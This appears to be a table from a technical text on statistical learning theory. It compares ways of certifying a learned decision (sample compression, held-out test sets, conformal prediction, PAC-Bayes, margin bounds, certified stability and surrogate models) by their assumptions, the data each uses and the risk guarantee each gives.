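All the methods in the table assume independent observations from one distribution, except that conformal prediction's average guarantee only needs all orderings of the observations to be equally likely.

| Method | What it assumes about the learner | Data it uses | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferent compression | Dropping unselected observations never changes the selection, and the selected ones rebuild the decision | All data for both training and certification | High-confidence bound on V for the decision obtained |
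| Test set | Nothing | Labelled data kept out of training | High-confidence bound on V for the frozen decision |
| Validation with support constraints | Convex program | Design data plus fresh tests | High-confidence bound on V |
| Conformal prediction | Nothing, if the model is fixed before calibration | Labelled calibration data | Average coverage, or a high-confidence bound for the calibrated set |
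| PAC-Bayes | Prior chosen without the certifying data | All data, or the part not used to build the prior | High-confidence bound on the average V of a randomized decision |
| Margin bound | Known limits on the size of the decision and observation vectors, and a suitable form of constraint | All data for both training and certification | High-confidence bound on V for every decision in the region |
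| Certified stability | Finite intervals for the weights and losses | Training data, usually with a labelled validation set | High-confidence bound on the average gap between new and training loss |
| Surrogate | Nothing about the original, but a surrogate with its own bound | Data for the surrogate plus separate inputs, without labels if the claim is about error rates | High-confidence bound on the original's error |
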